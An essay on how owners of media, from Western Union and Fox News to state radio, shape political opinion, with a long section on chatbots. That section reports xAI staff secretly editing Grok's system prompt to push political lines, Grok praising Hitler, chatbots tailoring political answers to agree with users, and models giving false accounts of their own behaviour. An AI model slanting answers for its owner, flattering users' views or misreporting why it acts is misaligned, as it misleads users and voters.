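Private owners controlled older media for decades, whereas the longest chatbot experiment on political opinion lasted a few months. Economists have used election results to estimate how many votes some of these older outlets changed. Fox News probably added a few tenths of a percentage point to the Republican vote in 2000. Sinclair shifted its local stations' news to the right without losing many viewers. But the slant of American newspapers depends much more on their readers than on their owners.

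### Western Union and the election of 1876

In 1866 the telegraph company Western Union took over its main rivals, gaining what Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866* calls "a nearly total monopoly" in the United States. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, sent its reports to newspapers over Western Union's wires. Blondheim's *News over the Wires* describes the AP as the country's first private national monopoly. The AP wrote most of the national news, and Western Union carried it.

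The Associated Press (AP) and Western Union both had reasons to favour Rutherford Hayes, the Republican candidate for president in 1876. William Henry Smith, a powerful figure at the AP, was a close friend of Hayes, and the telegraph industry had been close to the Republicans since the Civil War. Western Union also needed political allies in Washington because it wanted to block proposals for a government telegraph.

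Hayes's Democratic opponent, Samuel Tilden, won more votes nationwide and had 184 electoral votes, one short of a majority. Hayes had 165 and needed all 20 still in dispute.

The most serious accusation is that Western Union used its customers' private messages to help Rutherford Hayes in the 1876 presidential election. The company kept a copy of every telegram. According to History News Network, it leaked one to the New York Times, which supported Hayes, to stop him from conceding. In two other accounts of election night, Western Union leaked nothing and only delivered messages for a customer. In The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876*, Times editor John Reid pressed the Republican chairman to tell party leaders in three states not to concede, then took the telegrams to Western Union himself. A Dickinson College course blog instead credits Daniel Sickles, a former congressman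 who found the chairman drunk and sent telegrams in his name.

The later fight over the telegrams is better documented. *Reversing The Whispering Gallery of Dionysius* (Jepsen, 2014) describes how a Democratic committee in the House demanded Republican telegrams about Louisiana, while a Republican committee chairman in the Senate demanded telegrams about an alleged Democratic bribe in Oregon. Western Union's president, William Orton, resisted both. He warned that if one party's messages became public, the other's would too. The House threatened the company's executive committee with prison, and in January 1877 the executive committee agreed to release about 3,000 telegrams.

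In October 1878 the New York Tribune published coded telegrams proving that Democrats had conspired to buy electoral votes. The newspaper would not name its source. Most people assumed the telegrams were among those Western Union had given to Congress, in which case a politician could have leaked them.

Western Union had the motive and the means to help Hayes, but the evidence that it leaked telegrams for him in 1876 is thin. The company's effect on the election is also hard to judge. A commission of eight Republicans and seven Democrats gave Hayes every disputed electoral vote, and Jepsen concludes that the fight over the telegrams had little effect on the result. Nobody has measured how many votes the AP's reports won for him. The economist Tianyi Wang found that in the 1840s, telegraphed news from Washington increased political participation but had little detectable effect on the parties'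 vote shares. That was before Western Union's monopoly, so the finding cannot show what a partisan monopolist could achieve.

The power to read private messages still matters. A company that stores chatbot conversations may hold the questions of politicians and journalists.

### How many votes Fox News won

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative cable channel, in October 1996. Cable systems had limited room for channels, and cable companies signed deals with Fox at different times, so one town might have the channel in 2000 while its neighbour did not. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare 9,256 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in similar towns without it. They estimated that Fox gained the Republicans about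 200,000 votes nationwide in the 2000 election, in which George W. Bush won the decisive state, Florida, by 537 votes.

Towns that got Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans before it arrived, and towns that got it only after 2000 showed no similar shift in the 2000 election. This suggests that Fox did not simply reach towns that were already becoming more conservative. Republican candidates for the Senate also gained about 0.7 points, even in races that Fox barely covered, so the channel seems to have changed people's general political leanings as well as their opinion of Bush.

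The effect on viewers was larger than these figures suggest, because most people who could get Fox did not watch it. In one calculation, having Fox on cable raised the share of residents who watched it in a given week by 12.7 percentage points, and the Republican vote share by 0.42 points. Dividing the second by the first, with a small correction for turnout, implies that Fox persuaded about 3.4% of viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican to do so. The estimates range from 3% to 8% when viewers are defined as everyone who remembers watching in the past week, and from 11% to 28% when they are limited to people who recorded at least half an hour in a diary.

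*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classed as having no cable access to Fox did have it. With better data, the estimated gain falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu also studied later elections, when almost every cable system carried Fox, by comparing places where it had different channel numbers. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and Fox's number varied largely for reasons unrelated to politics. It did not predict how an area had voted in 1996, or how much local satellite subscribers, who had a different channel list, watched Fox. A typical difference in channel number led people to watch Fox for about 2.5 more minutes a week, which raised the Republican vote share among those viewers by 0.3 points. The same extra time with MSNBC, a rival news channel, had no clear effect.

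They then built a model to estimate how much power the channels had over whole elections:

| Election | Change in Republican vote share without Fox on cable | Largest swing available to one owner of Fox, CNN and MSNBC |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −0.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 2004 | −3.6 points | 21.2 points |
| 2008 | −6.3 points | 28.9 points |

The last column compares two extreme cases, in which a single owner slants all three channels to win as many votes as possible for either the Republicans or the Democrats. Fox's estimated effect grew because its audience roughly doubled and its coverage moved further to the right.

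The later figures are less reliable than the estimate for 2000, which is similar to the result from the comparison of towns. If the later figures are right, Barack Obama would have won in 2008 by about 20 points instead of 7 without Fox. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than he and Martin had expected. The model uses channel numbers to estimate the effect of watching a few extra minutes a week, then extrapolates to the removal of the entire channel over several years. Some Fox viewers would presumably have found conservative news elsewhere.

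### Did Fox give up viewers for its politics?

Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that Fox would have attracted the most viewers with a slant much closer to the centre than its actual one, which makes it less likely that Murdoch had simply noticed an audience other channels neglected. In 2008 the average viewer watched Fox for about an hour a week, and they estimated that a more centrist Fox would have added 35 minutes. Fox's actual slant was close to the one that would have won the most votes for Republicans, and by 2008 it was slightly further right.

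Murdoch could have had good business reasons to accept a smaller audience, although the choice looks political. The highest ratings do not always bring the highest profits. In 2015 Fox got 64% of its revenue from the fees that cable companies pay to carry it, and a cable company will probably pay more for a channel that differs from the others. Advertisers may also value some viewers more than others.

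### Do newspapers follow their owners or their readers?

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, found little evidence that a daily newspaper's views depend on who owns it. American regulators have traditionally assumed that an outlet's views do depend on its owner, and have tried to spread ownership widely for that reason.

Gentzkow and Shapiro first identified phrases that members of one party in Congress used much more than members of the other. For example, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is “media bias” just good business?* (2006), Republicans who wanted to privatise part of Social Security, the state pension system, spoke of "personal accounts". A newspaper that often used Republican phrases scored as right-leaning. The researchers then compared these scores with the politics of the area each paper served, measured by local donations to political campaigns.

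Readers preferred papers that shared their politics, so a publisher who ignored local opinion would lose sales. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated the slant that would earn each paper the most money and compared it with the paper's actual slant. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant between papers, and the owner's identity for far less. Owners' ideology had no significant correlation with their papers' slant, according to a summary of the working paper. On this evidence, an owner with newspapers in a liberal city and a conservative one would usually let each suit its readers.

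This is strong evidence that owners do not routinely impose their politics, but it does not rule out that some do. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and an average over hundreds of papers can hide a few owners who interfere. Because the measure counts partisan phrases, it would also miss an editor who dropped a story about the owner's business. Cable news has too few channels for the same test.

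A slanted newspaper may not move its readers in the direction it leans. In a field experiment that DellaVigna and Kaplan describe, researchers gave people in the Washington area free subscriptions to either the left-leaning Washington Post or the right-wing Washington Times. The Post raised the share who said they had voted Democratic for governor from 29% to 36%. The Times also seemed to raise the Democratic share, though that increase could be due to chance.

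### Sinclair's local stations

Local television is a clearer case of an owner changing the news. By 2018 Sinclair Broadcast Group owned 193 American stations. According to Miho (2023), it sends them "must-run" segments, which are short commentaries or scripts that local staff have to include in the news whatever the area's politics. One of the commentators, Boris Epshteyn, had worked in Donald Trump's White House. Miho also reports that in 2016 Sinclair agreed to air interviews with Trump without adding commentary in return for exclusive access to his campaign.

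In September 2017 Sinclair bought the stations of a smaller company, Bonten. Ten of them, in seven local markets, produced their own news. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, compared these stations' transcripts from before and after the sale with those of rival stations in the same markets. After the sale, the former Bonten stations increased the share of airtime they gave to national politics by about three percentage points, or a quarter of the usual level, and cut the share for local politics by about 1.5 points.

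The stations also moved to the right by about one standard deviation, on a measure of slant adapted from Gentzkow and Shapiro's measure for newspapers. If the slant of local stations follows a bell curve, a station that started in the middle would end up further right than about 84% of them.

Viewer demand did not drive the change. The stations lost an estimated 600 households per programme, about 2.5% of a typical audience, although the loss could be due to chance. Three months may be too short for viewers to change their habits. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than their local rivals, but some may have been weak before Sinclair bought them.

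Sinclair saves money by making one national segment and sending it to all its stations, and Martin and McCrain think this explains at least part of the change. Coverage of scandals involving Trump rose about as much as coverage of foreign policy, which a company trying to protect him would not want. But the savings explain only why the news became more national, not why it shifted to the right, since a neutral segment would have been just as cheap to distribute. That shift probably reflects a political preference. The research measured broadcasts and audiences, and did not test whether Sinclair changed any votes.

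### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

Silvio Berlusconi built Mediaset, Italy's largest private television network, more than a decade before he entered politics. It reached different parts of the country at different times in the early 1980s. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people whose area got Mediaset early were more likely to vote for his party in 1994, when he first ran for office. The effect lasted for five elections. An earlier version of the paper defined early access as access before 1985, when the network showed only light entertainment.

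Berlusconi's aim was presumably commercial at first, since he can hardly have chosen game shows in 1982 to win an election in 1994. The early programmes did not need to contain propaganda to help him later.

Durante and colleagues found the effect mainly among the heaviest viewers, who were very young or elderly. They propose that entertainment television affected how children developed. People who grew up with it were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, which may have made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric.

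This mechanism is harder to establish than the link with votes. It also cannot explain how the elderly voted, since they were adults long before Mediaset existed. They may have grown fond of the channels and kept watching once these carried political news, or they may have thought well of the channels' owner.

### When an owner can ignore the audience

The newspaper publishers Gentzkow and Shapiro studied mostly gave readers the slant they wanted, but Sinclair did not do the same for its viewers. One reason is that people watch local television news for the weather, sport and crime as well as politics, so a viewer who dislikes a two-minute commentary may still stay for the forecast. An owner can also save more by using the same material on all its stations than it loses when a few viewers leave.

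An owner has even more freedom when the audience has no other source. Few newspapers in 1876 could get national news without Western Union's wires. In the comparison of towns, Fox had a smaller effect where cable systems offered more channels. An owner with enough money from other businesses can also accept a loss, as long as no other shareholders can object.

A chatbot bundles even more together than local news does. Few conversations touch on politics, and someone who relies on a chatbot for work may put up with a slanted answer about taxes. Users can switch easily, as ChatGPT's loss of ground to Gemini in 2026 suggests, but they will leave over a slant only if they notice it. Sinclair's viewers can turn to another station's report on the same event, but a chatbot's user sees a single answer.

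## Have owners already slanted AI systems?

In 2025 staff at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the answers of its chatbot, Grok, by putting political instructions into its system prompt. This is the best-documented case of a company slanting a chatbot. Researchers have since found political leanings in a later version of Grok, in the encyclopedia it writes and in rival companies' models, but they can rarely tell whether an owner wanted those leanings. Grok also contradicts Musk fairly often.

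### Grok and South Africa

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered many unrelated questions on X by talking about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary. Another had posted a video of a kitten playing with water in a sink, as the propaganda researcher DiResta (2025) noted in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. When users complained, Grok would apologise and then immediately bring up South Africa again, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

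xAI gave its account the next day, in a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The person had got round the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person.

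Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often promoted similar claims, and the Trump administration had just granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans. That makes him an obvious suspect but doesn't show that he gave the order. A Grok reply quoted by SpaceDaily attributed the instruction to "my creators at xAI". Chatbots often generate false explanations of their own behaviour, so xAI's statement is much better evidence that the instruction existed.

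### The changes of February and July

Three months earlier, users had found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that a new employee who used to work at OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, and that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line, but in tests that April, Grok still did not name Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation on X, though it had done so before. The Decoder suspects that xAI had also changed the model in other ways, but an ordinary update could have had the same effect.

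The change in July followed public complaints from Musk. Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day.

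The company later blamed a different set of instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation that an update on the night of 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. One was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, so an extremist post was likely to get an extremist reply. Either way, the instructions came from xAI, which almost certainly did not want this result.

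### Why a crude instruction gets noticed

If a system prompt includes a forceful line about South Africa without saying when it applies, the model may follow it in any conversation, even one about baseball or kittens. The line can also change the model's answers on other subjects. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general.

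A more careful author would have limited the instruction, as Velez and colleagues did in their experiment with hidden arguments about basic income.

A company can also change the model itself, which leaves no trace in the prompt. In 2024 Anthropic found the parts of Claude's network that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them, producing a demonstration model that constantly brought up the bridge. Platformer uses this example to show that such a change takes far more work than editing a prompt. Anthropic wanted the effect to be obvious, but a company could use the same technique more subtly.

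People learned of the incidents at xAI because something went visibly wrong or because users could read the prompt, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often companies make less noticeable changes.

### What the July instructions did to ordinary answers

The New York Times measured the slant in Grok's less dramatic answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with system prompts xAI had used at different times. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it named the left.

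By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The reporters also tested a version sold to businesses, which lacks the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that the instructions caused most of the slant.

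Some changes to Grok can be traced to Musk's own wishes. Grok once told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his favourite causes, WBUR (2025) reported. The programmer Simon Willison found that Grok checked Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

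### Who gets an answer

The Times looked at how Grok's answers changed over time, but a chatbot can also give different people different answers on the same day. To measure this, the political scientist Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, randomly assigning political views to the simulated users.

In the conversations about abortion, for example, a simulated user chatted for several turns and revealed a position on a scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Other simulated users asked without revealing a position first. Two language models graded each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and a human coder checked a sample of 700. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it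 set out both sides without endorsing any view.

Audits that average a system's answers can miss how it behaves. Suppose one system refuses to answer anyone, and the auditor scores each refusal as a 5. A second system gives everyone a compromise position, which also scores 5. A third gives liberals answers that score 8 and conservatives answers that score 2. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, all three systems average 5, but only the second takes a moderate position.

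The six systems did differ widely on abortion:

| System | Share of answers that were refusals | Average position, from the lowest user group to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | none |

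GPT-5.5 gave strong liberals a strongly liberal answer and strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives, sometimes a liberal one and sometimes a conservative one, but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their models to be politically neutral, but both models answered strong liberals and strong conservatives differently.

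When asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, every system leaned towards the user's taste, which shows that they can all agree with users. Their reserve on abortion therefore reflects how developers have trained or instructed them. On climate change, four systems gave sceptics and believers almost the same answer, in line with the scientific consensus. Gemma did too when it answered, but it avoided the question with about half the sceptics. Grok averaged 9.64 out of 10 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 for strong sceptics. It usually told sceptics that humans cause warming but played down how serious it is, and in about a quarter of its answers to them it took their side outright.

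The abortion averages are less reliable than they look because most systems rarely answered. Grok's averages are based on 122 answers. Timoneda also tested the least favourable assumption about how the systems would have answered the questions they refused. Under that assumption, the only result that still held was GPT-5.5's tendency to move towards the user on abortion.

### From Grok 3 to Grok 4.3

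Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study, so it is possible to compare the two versions. (One model graded this comparison, so the figures differ slightly from those in the table.)

Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had asked three times. It then took one with 56% of strong liberals and 68% of moderate ones. It tended to agree with whoever was asking, and its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. It took a position with strong conservatives only twice, and both times it opposed legal abortion completely.

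Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives and answered more of them. By the third request it had answered 62% of moderate conservatives and 32% of strong conservatives, with answers averaging 3.58 and 0.83. But it no longer agreed with liberals. Its answers to them averaged 4.7 at the first request and 3.9 by the third. An auditor who scored refusals as 5 would have seen the overall average fall from 5.10 to 4.72 and might have concluded that little had changed.

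The new pattern fits Musk's stated aims. Miller (2026) reported for Fox News that in early 2026 he was promoting another version, Grok 4.20, as "BASED", internet slang for unapologetically anti-woke. But the audit cannot show that xAI intended the change. Developers repeat much of the post-training for each new version, with new examples and new ratings, and this can shift political answers by accident. People who rate answers also tend to prefer those that agree with them, so models learn to be agreeable. This could explain why Grok 4.3 agrees with conservatives, but not why it stopped agreeing with liberals. Only xAI's training records could show whether the change was intended, and nobody can rerun the test on Grok 3 because it is no longer available.

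A simple questionnaire would have missed all this, because Grok 4.3 refused 98% of the time when users revealed nothing about themselves, and its few answers averaged exactly 5. The business version of Grok that looked neutral to the Times in 2025 could have had a similar pattern, which the reporters did not design their questions to find.

### Grokipedia's politicians

Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its articles are public, so everyone reads the same text and outsiders can compare it with Wikipedia. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its articles also reach people who never visit the site.

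*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians, from Andrew Jackson to members of the current Congress. Wikipedia, for example, says that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia's sentence about the same event begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". For each sentence, a language model estimated how likely its author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between these two estimates across its sentences.

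In a February 2026 comparison of 1,162 politicians' biographies, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of the Republicans. Their average lean was 0.053 on Wikipedia and 0.180 on Grokipedia. Grokipedia's version also leaned further right for 53% of the Democrats, but their average was the same on both sites. The differences for these politicians were almost the same in November, although xAI seems to have rewritten part of Grokipedia between the two dates.

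Ideology explains most of the difference between the parties. For 1,022 politicians, Koch and Posztos had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to about 1 for the most conservative. Lean rises with this score in both encyclopedias, but about twice as steeply in Grokipedia (0.437 per unit against 0.210). They summarise the gap between the encyclopedias in a formula:

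shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A Democrat at −0.3 hardly moves, one at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05, and a Republican at 0.5 moves right by about 0.18. The researchers conclude that Grokipedia spreads politicians further apart rather than favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. But a politician at zero moves right by 0.067, and a conservative moves further than an equally extreme liberal.

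They also looked for signs that Grokipedia favoured Musk's allies. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172. Those of 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it hadn't spent money moved right by 0.156, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the test rules out strong favouritism but not slight favouritism.

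The study's main weakness is that the classifier cannot distinguish supporting a position from describing it. DeWine is a longstanding opponent of abortion, and a biography that says more about his views may score as conservative even if it doesn't endorse them. The slope was still about twice as steep among the articles closest in length to Wikipedia's, so length alone does not explain the result. Wikipedia may have a slant of its own, and nobody has checked whether ChatGPT or Claude would write these biographies in the same way, so the steeper slope could be typical of language models in general rather than something Musk wanted.

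Grokipedia's choice of sources is easier to criticise. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that 5.5% of its articles at launch cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. One of the paper's two authors works part-time for a Wikimedia business, but independent ratings of websites gave a similar result. Grokipedia's articles on elected officials and controversial subjects also differed more from Wikipedia's than its other articles did, though this alone does not show which way they leaned.

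### Gemini's images and the lean to the left

The best-known case on the other side of politics is Google's. In February 2024 its Gemini image generator produced Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope. Even users who asked for white Founding Fathers got a more diverse group, so DiResta infers that something was altering requests before they reached the model. Google seems to have been trying to prevent the opposite fault, such as showing every lawyer as a man. It paused the feature, apologised and began fixing it. Like the instruction about South Africa, Google's correction applied in places where it made no sense, and users noticed immediately. Google had still replaced what users asked for with its own view of what people ought to see.

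Most chatbots also lean left on political questionnaires. In one study cited by Timoneda, 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online test. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that when ChatGPT had no information about a user, its answers were most like those it gave left-leaning users. But questionnaires may exaggerate the lean. In another study cited by Timoneda, most models leaned left on questionnaires but chose like moderates when asked to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums.

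So many competing companies are unlikely to have ordered their models to lean the same way. The models learn from similar text, and developers train them with similar kinds of ratings. Grok is also evidence against such orders, because an early audit in 2023 found that it leaned left even though xAI's leaders had presented it as the alternative to "woke" chatbots.

### How often Grok contradicts Musk

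Musk has had full control of Grok since its launch, but it still does not reliably agree with him. In early 2025 it disagreed with him on immigration, transgender rights and diversity programmes, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The Independent's *Musk claimed his AI chatbot Grok would be ‘truth-seeking.’* When Musk called its answer on political violence "objectively false", Grok told another user that it did not fully agree and gave figures, as The New World's *Rats in a sack* recounts. In November 2026 it criticised him for friendly exchanges with a Nazi on X (Landymore, 2026, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*).

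Journalists pick such replies because they are funny, so the replies don't show how Grok usually behaves. Far better evidence comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of 1.67 million requests in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity to check a fact between February and September 2025. Both bots, like professional fact-checkers, were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. xAI was rewriting Grok's prompt that summer to push it rightwards, yet on average over the whole period Grok still corrected Musk's side more than the other.

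Grok was a mediocre fact-checker. In a sample of 100 posts, its ratings on X matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the humans matched one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok outside X agreed with the humans more often. Grok's verdicts still reach many people. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and counted roughly thirty Grok answers for every post that displayed a correction from X's volunteer fact-checkers.

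An owner's control is limited partly because changing a model's answers on one subject can affect its answers on others. A company that trains a model to be accurate about medicine and history will probably find it harder to make the same model deny well-known facts about political violence. A blunt instruction to be less "politically correct" can lead a model to praise Hitler. A developer with time and money can work around this by changing only the model's answers to one question, or to one group of users.

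Grok's public disagreements with Musk may make it more useful to him by making it look independent, since people are harder to persuade when they suspect a chatbot of bias. But not everyone sees Grok as independent. *@Grok Is This True?* showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks and named the bot that had written them. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

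## What did governments gain from controlling radio and television?

Governments that controlled radio and television could broadcast their own message and keep their opponents off the air, whereas Elon Musk can rewrite Grok's instructions but cannot shut down rival chatbots. Economists estimate that radio added about three percentage points to the Nazi vote in March 1933, and that Russia's only independent national channel reduced the governing party's vote by about nine points in 1999. But controlling most of the news did not keep Alberto Fujimori in power in Peru or Viktor Orbán in Hungary.

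### German radio before and after January 1933

The Nazis took over a radio system that their opponents had already made political. A 1926 regulation had banned party politics from German radio. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations Germany owed for the First World War. The government campaigned against the referendum on the air, and from then on radio carried political news that favoured the government. In the 1930 election campaign, every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. In late 1932 the government put the regional stations under the Interior Ministry and made them all carry a daily "Government Hour".

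On 30 January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, which gave him control of this system five weeks before an election. Hitler had never been allowed on the radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times during the campaign. Nazi officials made 28 appearances, compared with four in the previous ten years. They let only one other party on the air, their coalition partner.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) sought to isolate the effect of radio in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* by estimating signal strength in 958 districts from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain in between. Districts with good reception differed from the rest in other ways because transmitters stood near big cities, so the researchers adjusted for population, social make-up, distance from a city and votes cast in 1924.

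Two further checks make their result more convincing. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, reception had no significant link with the Nazi vote. Later, the link reversed when the political content of the broadcasts did. Between 1928 and 1930 the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could get radio, but between November 1932 and March 1933 it grew faster there. A hidden difference between districts could explain this only if its effect had reversed at the same time as the broadcasts.

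| Election | Slant of political radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | against the Nazis | 18.2% | 22.3% | 36.8% |
| March 1933 | for the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% | 9.8% |

The persuasion rate is the share of the audience that changed its behaviour because of the broadcasts. The estimate depends on a guess that four voters listened for each radio subscription.

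Radio therefore accounts for about a quarter of what the Nazis gained between November 1932 and March 1933. It probably helped them less than it had hurt them because they aimed their 1933 campaign at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio, and because they had only five weeks. It is also easier to turn people against a party than to win them over to it.

Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. He had an interest in saying so, and the estimates don't support him. Hitler became chancellor while radio was working against him, after conservative politicians misjudged their negotiations. Before the March election, his government also arrested Communist leaders and suspended most civil liberties.

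### Where antisemitic broadcasts backfired

Once in power, the Nazis had cheap radios mass-produced, and the share of households with a radio rose from 33% in 1934 to 65% in 1938. To see whether the broadcasts changed what ordinary Germans did, Adena and colleagues counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by other Germans. Both were more common where radio reception was better.

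Radio's effect varied sharply between towns. It was largest in towns with a history of antisemitism, which the researchers measured by whether people there had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, or by support for an extreme nationalist party in 1924. In towns with a sizeable Jewish community but no such history, radio reduced both the letters and the deportations.

Adena and colleagues conclude from this result that the broadcasts must have changed some minds, and that people who found the message unbelievable may have come to think worse of the regime. If the broadcasts had changed no opinions and only let antisemites know that they would go unpunished, denunciations could have risen in some towns but could hardly have fallen in others. An attack six centuries earlier is a very indirect measure of what a town's residents believed, though the 1924 vote shows a similar pattern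 in where propaganda worked best.

### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Hutu hardliners close to Rwanda's government founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) as a private station in 1993. In April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Extremists took over the government within days, and RTLM's presenters began speaking for it. They called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority and made clear that the authorities would not punish anyone who took part. By late July the killers had murdered at least 500,000 Tutsis.

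People listened to RTLM because they trusted it for news. On the morning after the president's death, it reported on the situation while the official station, Radio Rwanda, apparently played only classical music.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the radio station RTLM caused. A hill between a village and the transmitter can block the signal, and whether there is a hill in the way has little to do with how violent the village would otherwise have been. For each of 1,065 villages, he calculated how much of the village had reception. He then compared villages within the same commune, a larger local district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation in the violence by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted.

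The signal reached only about a tenth of the area of a typical village. Where coverage was 23 percentage points higher, about 12 to 13% more people took part in the violence. Receiving another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the roughly 509,000 prosecutions, or 10%, to RTLM. The share was much higher for militia crimes, at about 22,000 of the 77,000 people prosecuted, or 29%. Of those 22,000, 16,000 joined because of broadcasts that reached neighbouring villages. RTLM accounted for about 29,000 of the 432,000 people prosecuted for less organised attacks, or 7%.

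### The challenges to the 10% estimate

The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued that popular accounts blamed radio too much. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* draws on his interviews with 210 convicted perpetrators. Of those who answered the question, 85% said radio had not led them to take part. Nobody named it as their main reason, although prisoners might have welcomed an excuse. Most said a local official or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. The timing also counts against a very large effect, because most of the killing took place in April and the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May or later.

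These findings could be consistent with the 10% estimate. Straus also found that the minority who blamed radio had committed more violence and were more likely to have led others. If RTLM mobilised local leaders who then went from house to house, most of their recruits would truthfully say that a neighbour had persuaded them, and many would live outside the station's range.

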